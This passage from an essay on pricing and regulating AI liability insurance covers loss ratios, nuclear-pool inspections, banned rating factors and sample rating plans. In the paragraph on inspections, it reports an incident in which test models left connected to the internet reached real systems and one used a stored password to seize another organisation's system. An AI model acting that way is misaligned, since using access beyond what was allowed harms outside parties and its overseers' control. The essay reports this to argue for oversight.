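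Trout disagrees with their conclusion but accepts much of the argument. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though AIUC did not fund the article. He concedes that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of one lab's technology against another's, and that without accurate prices they lose an important tool against moral hazard. But they have other tools, such as setting conditions of cover. Cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could require defences against hidden instructions.

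Trout's evidence on pricing is the cyber loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums). US cyber insurers had a loss ratio of only 32.4 percent in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world that year. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. He concludes that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall, but acknowledges that these ratios are weak evidence of how well they price individual customers.

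Even the conclusion about overall pricing is less certain than it looks. Trout puts a normal target for the loss ratio between 40 and 60 percent and says that lower ratios suggest overpricing, so 32.4 percent may mean that insurers charged too much. He also gives NotPetya's insured losses as $3 billion. US cyber premiums were around $2 billion a year at about that time, so a ratio of 32.4 percent implies claims of roughly $650 million. Most of the NotPetya losses must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers abroad, which partly explains why cyber insurers' results looked good in 2017.

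A loss ratio alone also can't show whether customers became safer. If an insurer collects $100 million and pays $70 million in claims, its ratio is 70 percent. If it then doubles its prices and the same customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 35 percent. Something like this may have happened after the ransomware wave, when, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. New exclusions would also lower the ratio, as would real improvements in security.

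CSIS says the cyber insurance market matured without the means to check customers' security, so insurers priced risk without making customers reduce it. It also says underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice. These claims seem to conflict, but they could both be true if companies bought the safeguards listed on the application form and nobody checked how well they used them. Testing whether the requirements prevented attacks would mean comparing attacks on insured companies before and after a new requirement with attacks on similar companies that didn't face it. None of the loss-ratio figures provide this comparison. Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case on the narrower question of whether premiums reward one company for being more careful than another, and Trout largely concedes the point.

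They would rather have the law require companies to report risks and incidents, and they praise California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires this of large AI companies. SB 53's incentives are also small, because it caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Anthropic currently takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. But a reporting law would give insurers data they have failed to collect themselves, so it would help even if Trout is right about the rest.

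### Less use instead of more care

Trout's main reply is that a crude price can still do some good. Economists distinguish between care, the precautions someone takes each time they do something risky, and activity, how much of it they do. A driver can take more care by slowing down or reduce activity by driving fewer miles. An insurer that knows only a company's size and industry can't reward care, but it can make a risky activity more expensive, and companies will then do less of it. Trout thinks this matters for AI because competition may be pushing labs to deploy their products faster and more widely than is good for society.

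Claims-based premiums could plausibly change what deployers do. The retailer's base rate of $80 per thousand conversations is 8 cents each, and the lender pays 20 cents. The lender will use an agent only for conversations where it saves more than 20 cents. Fewer borrowers will be hurt if staff handle the rest and make fewer mistakes, but borrowers may be no better off if they are left with an unhelpful web page.

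The premiums are too small to make any lab delay a release. A $30 million premium is 0.04 percent of Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $68 billion, and even the $200 million premium for a $2 billion policy would be 0.29 percent. A flat annual premium also doesn't discourage use, because the lab pays the same amount whether its agents carry out a million tasks or a billion. The premium has to rise with use to affect activity, which is another reason to prefer completed actions to company size as the exposure base.

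Charging by usage also gives a lab no reason to make each action safer. Two labs with the same volume of use would pay the same premium even if one lab's model caused ten times as much harm. Regulators can accept this as a fair way to share costs while better measures develop, but an insurer shouldn't claim that it rewards safety.

### How nuclear insurers price a few customers with rare losses

Nuclear insurance is a closer match for labs than cyber insurance, because it covers a few large operators whose worst losses almost never happen. When the US government began licensing commercial nuclear plants after the Second World War, utilities largely stayed away, in part because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry liability cover, clarified who was liable, and provided government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers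 pooled their capacity in what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

The pool can't rely on each plant's claims, since nearly all plants have none for a serious accident. According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and their findings produce an engineering rating factor that can add a surcharge to the base premium. The factor correlates with the federal nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. This suggests that the insurers' engineers see much the same problems as the regulator's. The correlation doesn't show that the surcharge made plants safer, because the regulator was inspecting the same plants and has far greater powers over them.

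Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate the accident rate insurers seemed to expect, which was about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). An official study from the 1970s had put the rate at one in 20,000. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging, but insurers add a margin when they are unsure, so some of the apparent accuracy may have been caution.

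Inspections would suit labs better than claims for the same reason. Almazora describes an incident in which a testing environment that should have been offline was left connected to the internet, and four Anthropic models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system. Anthropic notified everyone affected and suspended some of its cybersecurity tests. An inspector who checked the connection beforehand could have prevented the incident. A claims-based premium won't change if nobody sues.

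If inspectors could change a lab's premium by up to 40 percent, the $200 million premium for a $2 billion policy could change by up to $80 million a year. That is only about ten hours' revenue for Anthropic, but it would pay for a lot of security engineers. On OpenAI's current cover, the change would be at most $12 million.

US nuclear insurers also have an industry-wide plan that puts part of each year's premium in a reserve and, about ten years later, refunds what the industry's losses haven't used up. The insurers don't have to work out which operator is safest from a record that contains almost no accidents. Because one operator's accident reduces everyone's refund, each operator has a reason to care how the others behave.

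A ten-year wait for a refund is too long for AI. If half of a $200 million premium went into the reserve, the lab could get $100 million back in a decade. A lab that expects to earn 10 percent a year on its money would value that at about $39 million today, and the managers who decide on this year's model may have left by then. A refund after three years would be worth about $75 million today, but it would come before insurers knew about many of the claims, so they would need the right to take some of it back. With four or five labs in the plan, each would bear only part of the cost of its own accident, so the plan would need inspections as well as refunds.

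A reactor changes slowly, while a lab may release several models between annual inspections. An insurer would therefore have to inspect how the lab tests, secures and releases its models, and inspect again when those procedures change.

### When the loss is bigger than the lab

Trout sees little need for insurers to correct labs' incentives on routine harms, because customers and courts already punish faulty products. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, for example, the customer finds out, the deployer pays, and enough of these cases will eventually accumulate to show which models cause more of them. Trout thinks insurance could do the most good with catastrophes that harm people who never chose to use the product.

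Pollution insurance offers some support for this distinction. Trout cites studies in which companies insured against frequent, small pollution sometimes took less care, while insurance against major leaks, such as those from underground storage tanks, seemed to reduce them. But insurers could learn from experience which tanks leak because there are so many of them, and they will have no such record for an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon.

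A lab that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. With a $2 billion insurance policy, the yearly savings look like this:

| Invented example | Most it can lose | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $500 billion | $250 million |
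| The lab's owners | $50 billion | $25 million |
| The insurer | $2 billion | $1 million |

If the precaution costs $100 million a year, it is well worth taking, but neither the lab nor the insurer has enough reason to pay for it. Taking it would lower a perfectly accurate premium by only about $1 million. No rating factor can fix this, because the premium reflects only the losses the insurer would pay.

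The number of labs that could pay a very large judgment has changed quickly. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, and he worried more about start-ups, including Anthropic. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. It could now pay $20 billion, although it has also committed much more than that to future computing. Smaller labs still couldn't, and no lab could pay for a bad enough catastrophe. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

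Trout proposes a mandate for these risks alone. A few leading labs would have to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, without the usual exclusions for events such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't use a captive insurer that covers only its parent company. He thinks a broad mandate that makes thousands of developers and deployers buy $100 million policies full of exclusions would do almost nothing for safety.

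Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell the cover Trout has in mind. From his conversations with them, he expects a few to offer hundreds of millions of dollars in cover at high prices, and the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He would therefore push the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make insurers pool the risk, much as nuclear insurers did. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and each lab would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their disasters. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

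The arithmetic above suggests that such a mutual would have to work through inspections and conditions, since its premiums would reflect only a small part of the harm. Who sets the conditions therefore matters, because the owners would be competitors with secrets to protect and a shared interest in easy rules. Trout points out that where courts judge negligence by common industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry may not want to raise the standard, because its customers would then lose more lawsuits. He prefers strict liability for this reason and would require the insurer to have a high financial rating. Regulators should also insist on seeing the inspection reports and on having the power to set minimum conditions themselves.

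To cover losses above the mutual's limit, Trout and colleagues suggest government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They estimate that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. Liability law would not make anyone pay for most of that lost output. A free government backstop would make the incentive problem worse, because labs would keep the profits from taking risks while taxpayers covered the worst losses. Trout suggests that the government charge labs a risk-based premium for the backstop, which would work like a tax on dangerous activity. The government would have no better claims data than insurers do, so it would also have to set the price from inspections.

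## Factors to prohibit or restrict

Some rating factors do harm even though they track cost accurately. Others, such as how urgently a customer needs cover, have nothing to do with cost. Regulators can ban a factor outright or take a milder step. They can cap how far it moves the premium, require insurers to disclose how they use it, or bar it until the insurer produces evidence for it.

The European Union tried milder rules on the use of sex as a rating factor before banning it. The European Commission proposed a ban in 2003 but was persuaded to drop it, according to Mabbett's *What is the point of banning discrimination on grounds of sex*. Instead, insurers received an exemption but had to publish statistics showing that differences in premiums reflected differences in risk. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals then challenged the exemption in a case about life insurance,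 summarised in Pinsent Masons' *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others*. On March 1, 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption, with effect from December 21, 2012. The court found that an exemption with no time limit was incompatible with the aim of equal treatment (European Commission, 2011).

Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018) shows that young men's higher car premiums closely matched their higher claims, so bad data was not the problem. Such evidence can satisfy a burden of proof, but it doesn't resolve the objection that insurers shouldn't use the trait at all.

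### The people an AI system serves

Suppose two recruitment agencies use the same AI agent to screen 20,000 applicants a year, and each expects one claim every ten years from somebody it wrongly rejected. One agency's applicants are mostly under 50, and a claim costs $200,000 on average. The other agency's applicants are mostly over 50, and a claim costs $300,000 because they take longer to find another job and lose more wages. With the same loadings as in the first example, the premiums are $40,000 and $60,000.

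The argument for allowing the $20,000 difference is that it is accurate. But the second agency's agent makes no more mistakes than the first's. The agency pays more because it serves more older people, and the easiest way to cut its premium is to serve fewer of them. An insurer that prices accurately would also give a discount to a business whose agent mostly harms low-paid people, because damages for lost wages are smaller when the injured person earns less.

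New York has already dealt with a similar problem in housing, where the tenants, like the agency's applicants, aren't the insurer's customers. Under the statute in FindLaw's *Affordable housing underwriting and rating*, an insurer of residential buildings can't ask about tenants' income or housing aid, or use that information to refuse or cancel a policy, raise the premium or restrict the cover. Before the law, Gothamist's *Insurance companies routinely deny NYC buildings with subsidized tenants* found questions to landlords about subsidised tenants in all but five of the 70 insurance applications it reviewed.

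Regulators shouldn't assume that existing law stops insurers from discriminating by protected class. *Understanding Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws* (Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, 2012) found that a surprising number of US jurisdictions had no law restricting insurers' use of race, national origin or religion. A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, to discriminate unfairly by protected class. But the regulation the state adopted in August 2023 was for life insurers, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024).

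Deleting a trait from the pricing model doesn't remove its effect. Suppose agencies that place nurses have older applicants than other agencies do. With age in the model, the insurer finds that nursing adds 5 percent to claims, apart from any effect of age. If the insurer deletes age and recalculates, nursing might add 20 percent, because that figure now also includes the effect of age.

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, looked for this effect in about 38,000 car policies from a German insurer. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. When the researchers dropped sex from their model, the correlation between its predictions and the real premiums barely changed, falling from 0.838 to 0.836. Sex had made little difference to most drivers' premiums, but for the youngest and oldest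 drivers, other variables partly replaced it. Engine power was probably one of them, since men aged 21 to 25 drove much more powerful cars than women of that age. The study used prices from 2011, so it shows only what insurers could do after the ban.

The researchers also tested a remedy that Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The insurer first fits the model with the forbidden trait included, so that the weights on the other factors don't absorb the trait's effect. It then keeps those weights and prices every customer as if they had the average value for the trait. Nursing would stay at 5 percent. The resulting prices predict claims slightly less well, and somebody has to hold data on the trait. For AI cover, an independent body could do the calculation on a sample of deployers' records, so that insurers never see the records.

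Regulators should prohibit pricing by protected traits of the people an AI system serves, and by any factor that loses its predictive power once a statistical model accounts for those traits. If a factor keeps some predictive power, the insurer should charge only for the predictive power that remains. The EU's guidelines similarly allow factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right.

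The ban should still let insurers price based on test results. If tests show that an agent wrongly rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, the insurer should be free to charge more for that gap, because the agency can remove it by fixing the agent.

### Incident reports, near misses and outside evaluators

Suppose an insurer adds $1,000 to the premium for every incident a customer reports. A careful deployer that has ten incidents a year and reports the eight it finds pays an extra $8,000. A careless one that has 30 and reports the three it finds pays an extra $3,000. Both would save money by looking less hard for incidents.

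If insurers used voluntary near-miss reports to set prices, deployers would stop submitting them, and insurers would lose the information. Insurers do have a reasonable argument for using the reports, since forty near misses at one lender may well mean that the next error will not be caught.

Aviation regulators faced the same choice. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Trout and colleagues propose a similar anonymous database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which severe incidents would have to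 be disclosed.

Anonymity would protect those who report to a public database, but an insurer knows which customer sent it a report. Personal insurance offers two precedents for restricting the use of such reports in pricing. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) concludes that charging people for their "propensity to ask questions or file complaints" is unfair discrimination. In California, an accident counts against a driver's safety record only if the driver was at least 51 percent responsible.

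Regulators should forbid insurers to raise a premium, refuse renewal or add an exclusion because a deployer voluntarily reported an incident or near miss, or let an outside evaluator examine its system. They should also forbid discounts for having few reports, which amount to the same thing. Three limits would keep deployers from abusing the rule:

- A paid claim counts as usual, even if the deployer reported the incident first.
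- If a report or an evaluator reveals a serious fault, the insurer can set a deadline for fixing it and charge more if the deployer misses the deadline.
- A deployer that caused the harm deliberately or falsified its report gets no protection.

### Willingness to pay

Suppose two retailers run identical agents, and each needs a $40,000 premium to cover its risk. One has spent months connecting its systems to the insurer's monitoring software and would find it hard to switch insurers. If the insurer charges that retailer $46,000 because switching would be hard, it is practising price optimisation, which means adjusting prices to what customers will tolerate.

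In a 2013 survey cited by the NAIC, 45 percent of large insurers used some form of price optimization, yet state regulators saw few filings that mentioned it. Maryland acted first, telling insurers in October 2014 to stop. By November 2015, 15 states and the District of Columbia had issued bulletins, policies or inquiries about the practice. Most reasoned that customers with the same expected costs should pay the same price, as the ban on unfair discrimination already requires.

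Insurers reply that they have always adjusted prices by judgement and that models only make the judgement more precise. They add that a model can spread a large increase over several years. The NAIC accepts gradual increases and doesn't require insurers to estimate which customers will tolerate them. However, its white paper mainly concerns personal insurance, and its draft bulletin lets each state decide whether to include businesses. Enforcement has also been uneven. Consumer Reports (2020) found that Allstate rate plans with "customer retention" models had taken effect in ten states despite the white paper.

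Since January 2022, the United Kingdom has had a simpler rule, which bars insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would if the customer were new. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had found that six million home and motor policyholders were paying high margins in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk, according to Intelligent Insurer (2020).

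In the FCA's own review, *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) estimated that the rule reduced motor premiums by £6.63 per policy and found no significant effect on home premiums. The FCA had predicted that motor customers would save £2.5 billion over ten years. Its central estimate is now £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion.

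| Average UK price | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | New customers paid £20.76 more | New customers paid £109.19 more |
| Home | Renewing customers paid £95.38 more | Renewing customers paid £49.17 more |

The motor figures make sense only after accounting for risk. Renewing drivers are safer on average, so they should pay less, but before the rule they were overpaying. After the rule, people who switched insurers every year lost some of their discounts.

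Regulators should prohibit price optimisation in AI cover and say explicitly that the ban covers business customers. Insurers should still be able to phase in a large rate change, as long as they treat all customers in a class alike and reach the full rate within about three renewals.

### Certificates from the insurer's own certifier

An insurer could give a discount only to customers who buy a certificate from a company it owns, or from one that pays the insurer for referrals. Besides the conflict of interest in testing, the discount may not be real. Suppose an insurer needs $100,000 to cover a lender. It sets the ordinary price at $110,000 and offers $90,000 to lenders with a certificate, which its sister company sells for $20,000. The lender pays $110,000 either way. The filing shows an 18 percent discount for safety, but the sister company collects $20,000 as a fee that rate regulators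 don't review.

Insurers have a respectable precedent for owning a certifier. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer that pays for fire damage wants honest tests of wiring. But Underwriters Laboratories served a whole industry, and a manufacturer could benefit from its label without buying insurance from one particular company.

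Regulators should therefore let insurers offer a discount for testing but prohibit them from tying it to tests by their own affiliates. A customer should get the same discount for a test of the same quality from any accredited firm, and Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to build the accreditation programmes this would need. Until there are enough accredited firms, the insurer should publish its test requirements and accept any independent report that meets them. If a customer can get the discount only by paying an affiliate, the regulator should count the fee as part of the premium.

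### The developer's nationality or brand

A developer's nationality is a poor measure of two legitimate concerns. An insurer might worry that a foreign government could get access to customers' data, or that it could never recover money from a lab with no assets in the country. It may therefore want to charge more for any model from a Chinese developer, or less for any model from a famous American one.

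A lender in Ohio can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without sending borrowers' data to China, while a lender that uses an American company's product might be sending data to several countries. The insurer can instead ask where the data goes and who can change the model. To account for recovery, it can give the discount for a lab's promise to pay in the vendor contract only if it could enforce that promise. Brand is a similarly weak guide to risk, since one developer's models can differ greatly in how often they cheat.

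Insurers should not price on a developer's nationality or brand by default, but regulators should let them charge more for a particular developer if they file loss data or security findings that support the surcharge. A government order barring a product from certain uses would also justify a surcharge, because the deployer may have to replace the product quickly. Any surcharge should apply only to the developer or product concerned and end once the problem is resolved.

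### Lawful opinions

Suppose two political news sites use AI agents to summarise the day's events, one for conservative readers and one for progressive readers. An insurer might charge more to the site with the angrier opponents because it expects more lawsuits against that site. The surcharge could be accurate, since even a failed lawsuit costs money to defend. But it would also let people who dislike a site raise its premiums by suing it.

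States have faced a similar problem in medical malpractice insurance. New York law bars insurers from refusing to cover health care providers, or charging them more, because they offer certain legally protected care, including abortion and gender-affirming care for patients from other states. California has a similar rule, which applies even to care that is unlawful elsewhere, according to an alert from the state's Attorney General. Lawsuits from other states could raise these providers' expected costs, but both states decided that the providers shouldn't pay higher premiums as a result.

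Officials can also misuse insurance to punish opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously let the association pursue its claim that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views on guns. A rule against rating by viewpoint would protect customers and would also protect insurers from such pressure.

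Regulators should prohibit insurers from basing premiums on the lawful viewpoints in an AI system's output or on the customer's politics. Insurers can base premiums on what the system does. For example, an agent that makes factual claims about thousands of named people creates a risk of defamation whatever its politics, and the insurer can measure that exposure by counting the people named.

### Unchecked answers and secret scores

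Insurance Thought Leadership reports that cyber insurance applicants commonly gave wrong answers about multi-factor authentication. Suppose 100 lenders, each with a $100,000 annual premium, get 20 percent off for telling their insurer that a person reviews every loan decision. If half of them are also wrong, those 50 lenders underpay by a total of $1 million a year. The insurer has to recover that from all its customers, including the lenders that told the truth.

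Regulators should prohibit discounts that rest only on a customer's answers to a questionnaire. The insurer can cancel the policy if an answer turns out to be false, but many wrong answers are honest mistakes, and cancelling after a loss may leave the injured person with nothing. The best argument for relying on the answers is that small deployers can't pay for an audit, but an automatic export of the agent's settings could be enough proof from them. Insurers can still use questionnaires to decide what to check.

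Regulators should require disclosure of secret scores rather than ban them outright. A vendor that combines 50 facts about a deployer into one number may have spent years on the formula, and publishing it would help competitors copy it and customers game it. The NAIC's suggested questions for insurers cover where outside data comes from, how the insurer knows it is accurate, and how a customer can correct it. The NAIC would let states keep commercially sensitive answers confidential. The regulator should see the whole formula, and the customer should see its own data and how each item affected the premium. If the vendor won't show the regulator the formula, the insurer shouldn't use the score.

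### Who pays for a ban

Insurers often object that every ban makes some customers pay for others. The objection is right about some of these rules and wrong about others:

| Rule | Who could pay more |
|---|---|
| No pricing by traits of the people served | Businesses that serve people with smaller damages |
| No surcharge for voluntary reports | Deployers with fewer incidents |
| No price optimisation | Customers who shop around |
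| No discount tied to one certifier | Nobody, if the other tests are as good |
| No nationality or brand factor without evidence | Users of safer models, until the evidence arrives |
| No pricing by viewpoint | Businesses whose agents attract fewer lawsuits |
| No discount for unchecked answers | Customers who give true answers but can't prove them |

Price optimisation makes some customers subsidise others with the same risk, so banning it removes that subsidy. Relying on unchecked answers also creates subsidies between customers when some answer incorrectly.

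A ban on pricing by personal traits, such as age, most clearly creates a subsidy, but the subsidy may be small. Suppose an insurer covers 900 recruitment agencies that should each pay $40,000 and 100 that should each pay $60,000 because their applicants are older. A single price for all of them would be $42,000. The 900 would each pay $2,000, or 5 percent, more than their own cost, and few would give up their insurance over that amount.

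*Understanding Insurance* (2014), a later version of the article by Avraham and colleagues, explains why the damage from a ban varies. Adverse selection depends on safer customers' willingness to pay, the size of the riskier group, and whether customers know their own risk. A ban weakens the incentive to take care only if customers can change the characteristic and changing it would reduce losses. For example, an agency can't make its applicants younger, and regulators don't want it to turn older ones away. Some classification is also wasteful, because insurers spend money to take good customers from one another without making anyone safer or better insured.

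Evidence from the EU's ban on pricing by gender is harder to interpret. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011) forecast that car premiums would rise by at least 11 percent for women aged 20 and life insurance premiums by about 30 percent for women aged 40. It also forecast that men aged 65 would get about 5 percent less income from pension annuities. Three weeks after the ban took effect, Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported an increase of £231 for women aged 17 to 19. But Newcastle University (2016) cites a study of 7 million quotes by the comparison site GoCompare, covering the year to November 2013, in which premiums fell by £146 overall. Premiums rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9.

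The two British figures cover different periods, and neither has a comparison group that was not subject to the ban. The £146 fall probably had other causes, and it could have hidden a larger increase for young women. The figures therefore support the direction of Oxera's forecast for young women but not its size.

Banning a rating factor can also raise the average premium. Oxera's work on Belgium and the Netherlands, cited by Aseervatham and colleagues, found that unisex car premiums were higher than the weighted average of men's and women's premiums. Possible reasons include the cost of new pricing systems and insurers' uncertainty about which customers would stay. Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner, in *Possible Market Implications of Unisex Insurance Pricing*, expect a ban to shrink the market more where insurance is voluntary, as AI cover mostly is.

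These drawbacks are a reason to keep each ban narrow and to give insurers time to adjust. The EU allowed nearly 22 months between the court's ruling and the end of pricing by sex. AI insurers have far less old pricing to replace, so a state could apply its bans to new policies at once and to existing ones when they renew.

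## Approving a rating plan and checking that it works

Once the prohibited factors are removed, a rating plan for AI liability cover can fit on one page. An admitted insurer would file that page with the state, along with the rules for applying it and the evidence for each number. The example plan below uses the limits already suggested for each factor, but its numbers are invented.

### A complete plan and three premiums

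The exposure base is 1,000 completed requests. A request counts as completed when the agent has answered a question or carried out an instruction. The base rate is $80, as in the first example, with one request per conversation.

| Factor | Level | Relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Answers questions about orders and products | 1.0 |
| Use case | Answers questions about financial products | 1.5 |
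| Use case | Approves loans or moves money | 3.5 |
| Model version | Lower-risk, standard or higher-risk class | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.25 |
| Independent test | Depends on the result | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Claims record | Depends on paid claims in the past three years | 0.9 to 1.25 |

An agent with a current test has a version relativity of 1.0, because the test already reflects the model.

Three deployers apply. A retailer runs a chatbot on a lower-risk model and has had one paid claim. A lender's agent can move money but has earned the full test credit and has no claims. A new savings app uses a higher-risk model and has no test results or claims record.

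| | Retailer | Lender | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Requests × base rate | $80,000 | $40,000 | $16,000 |
| Use case | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Model version | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Independent test | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Claims record | 1.09 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Annual premium | $69,760 | $100,800 | $30,000 |

To see what a factor contributes, a regulator can remove it and price everyone again. The insurer still needs the same total, so the base rate has to change too. If the insurer covers equal numbers of these three kinds of customer, the premiums (rounded) become:

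| Factor removed | Base rate | Retailer | Lender | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $69,800 | $100,800 | $30,000 |
| Use case | $135 | $118,000 | $48,700 | $33,800 |
| Model version | $76 | $82,500 | $95,400 | $22,700 |
| Independent test | $71 | $62,000 | $111,900 | $26,700 |
| Claims record | $78 | $62,300 | $109,000 | $29,200 |

Use case matters most. Removing it cuts the lender's premium by more than half and raises the retailer's by 69 percent. Removing the claims record changes no premium by more than 11 percent. A reviewer with limited time should spend most of it on use case.

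Removing the test credit lowers premiums for the two customers that never had a test. Whether this is fairer depends on the credit's accuracy. If tested agents cause a fifth fewer claims, the lender now overpays, but if they don't, the other two customers were paying for the lender's discount.

### Counting the same risk twice

Now the insurer wants to add a surcharge for agents that can open customer records. Of its 1,000 customers, 500 have agents that can send payments, and 400 of those agents can also open records. Among the other 500 agents, only 100 can open records. In this example, a customer whose agent can send payments costs the insurer $60,000 a year and any other customer costs $30,000, whether or not the agent can open records.

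An insurer that looks at one factor at a time won't see this. Customers whose agents send payments cost twice as much as the rest, so that relativity is 2.0. Customers whose agents open records cost $54,000 on average and the rest cost $36,000, which suggests a relativity of 1.5. But the 1.5 comes entirely from the payments, because most agents that open records also send payments. Multiplying the two relativities charges for the same risk twice:

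| What the agent can do | Customers | True cost | Price with both factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send payments and open records | 400 | $60,000 | $69,231 |
| Send payments only | 100 | $60,000 | $46,154 |
| Open records only | 100 | $30,000 | $34,615 |
| Neither | 400 | $30,000 | $23,077 |

The insurer collects the right total, so its overall results look fine even though 500 customers pay too much and the other 500 pay too little. A competitor with better relativities could take the customers who overpay.

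The usual remedy is to estimate all the factors together with a generalized linear model, a statistical method that measures each factor's effect while holding the others constant. Here it would give 2.0 for payments and 1.0 for records. NAIC (2025) describes an alternative in its draft *Model Review Manual*, a guide for staff who help states review pricing models. The insurer applies its existing factors first, then fits the new factor only to the differences that remain. The manual also suggests asking for a correlation matrix, which shows how closely each pair of factors moves together.

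With few claims, neither method can separate the two effects reliably. The manual warns that these models treat their data as fully credible however little there is. But a regulator can see from the customer list, before anyone makes a claim, that the two factors overlap. Of the agents that send payments, 80 percent can open records, compared with 20 percent of the others. When two factors overlap this much and the insurer can't separate their effects, regulators should allow only the one with the clearer link to loss.

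### Reviewing the filing

The manual includes a checklist that state regulators adopted in 2021 for car and home insurance. Many states have no actuary of their own, so NAIC staff will review a model at a state's request and share the report with other participating states through a confidential database. The staff don't recommend whether to approve or reject the model. They give priority to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors working in ten or more states, so a small AI insurer would need the exception the manual allows for new products.

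A review should start with the definitions, because a vague definition can cost a customer more than any statistical error. The retailer's chatbot might issue refunds of up to $50. If that counts as moving money, its premium rises from $69,760 to $244,160. The filing needs a dollar threshold and a rule for refunds to the original card. A reviewer can test the wording by giving two underwriters the same ten agent descriptions and checking whether they assign each agent to the same class.

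Next, the regulator checks the evidence for each relativity. In this plan, the 3.5 relativity for moving money comes from assuming that claims are twice as frequent as the retailer's and cost 1.75 times as much. Trout and colleagues point out that bad financial advice from an agent creates much the same legal exposure as bad advice from an employee, so the insurer may have decent evidence on cost from lenders' old professional liability claims. It has no comparable source for how often agents cause such claims.

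Insurers that collect telemetry will be tempted to search it for anything that correlates with claims. The NAIC gives the example of a company that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least that strong if there is no real effect, so among 1,000 useless variables, one should reach 0.001 by luck. The insurer should therefore list the variables it tried and rejected, and give a sensible reason why each remaining factor raises or lowers losses.

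The regulator can then work out how much of each premium depends on judgement. If the insurer guessed that money-moving agents cause claims twice as often, replacing that factor of 2 with 1 reduces the lender's premium from $100,800 to $50,400, so half the premium depends on the guess. The guess may still be right, but the insurer should state in the filing how much of the premium depends on it and what data will replace it.

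Regulators should also check the combined effect of the caps. Rates under this plan can range from $57.60 to $437.50 per 1,000 requests. The insurer should file both figures and describe a realistic customer at each end. Model version and claims record can together raise a premium by 56 percent, but there is little evidence for either, so regulators should cap their combined surcharge at 40 percent.

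The insurer should also state in the filing when it updates each factor. The manual warns about characteristics that insurers record at first purchase and never check again. With AI, almost nothing about the customer stays fixed for a year, so the filing needs to include the rules described above for changes of use and model. Under those rules, the new firm would pay $50,000 for the year instead of $30,000 if its agent gained permission at the start of July to move money.

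Deployers need a way to appeal when a quote contains a mistake, such as the wrong model class. The insurer should answer within 30 days and refund any overcharge back to the date of the error. If the deployer and insurer disagree about a fact, such as what the agent can do, an independent tester can settle it. A deployer who thinks the relativity itself is wrong should complain to the regulator, because a wrong relativity affects everyone in the class.

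Finally, regulators should make approvals expire after one year for the list of model classes and after two years for everything else. To renew a factor, the insurer should have to submit new evidence, even if the number isn't changing. This goes further than NAIC, which suggests asking insurers how they will measure whether a model is going out of date and when they plan to replace it, and adds that past approval doesn't guarantee future approval.

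When the version, test and record relativities expire, they can return to 1.0. If the use-case relativity did the same, the lender would pay $28,800 for cover that needs a premium of $100,800, and the insurer would probably stop selling it. The old use-case relativity should therefore stay in force for existing customers until their next renewal, but the insurer should not sell new policies until it has filed again.

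### How long it takes claims to test a plan

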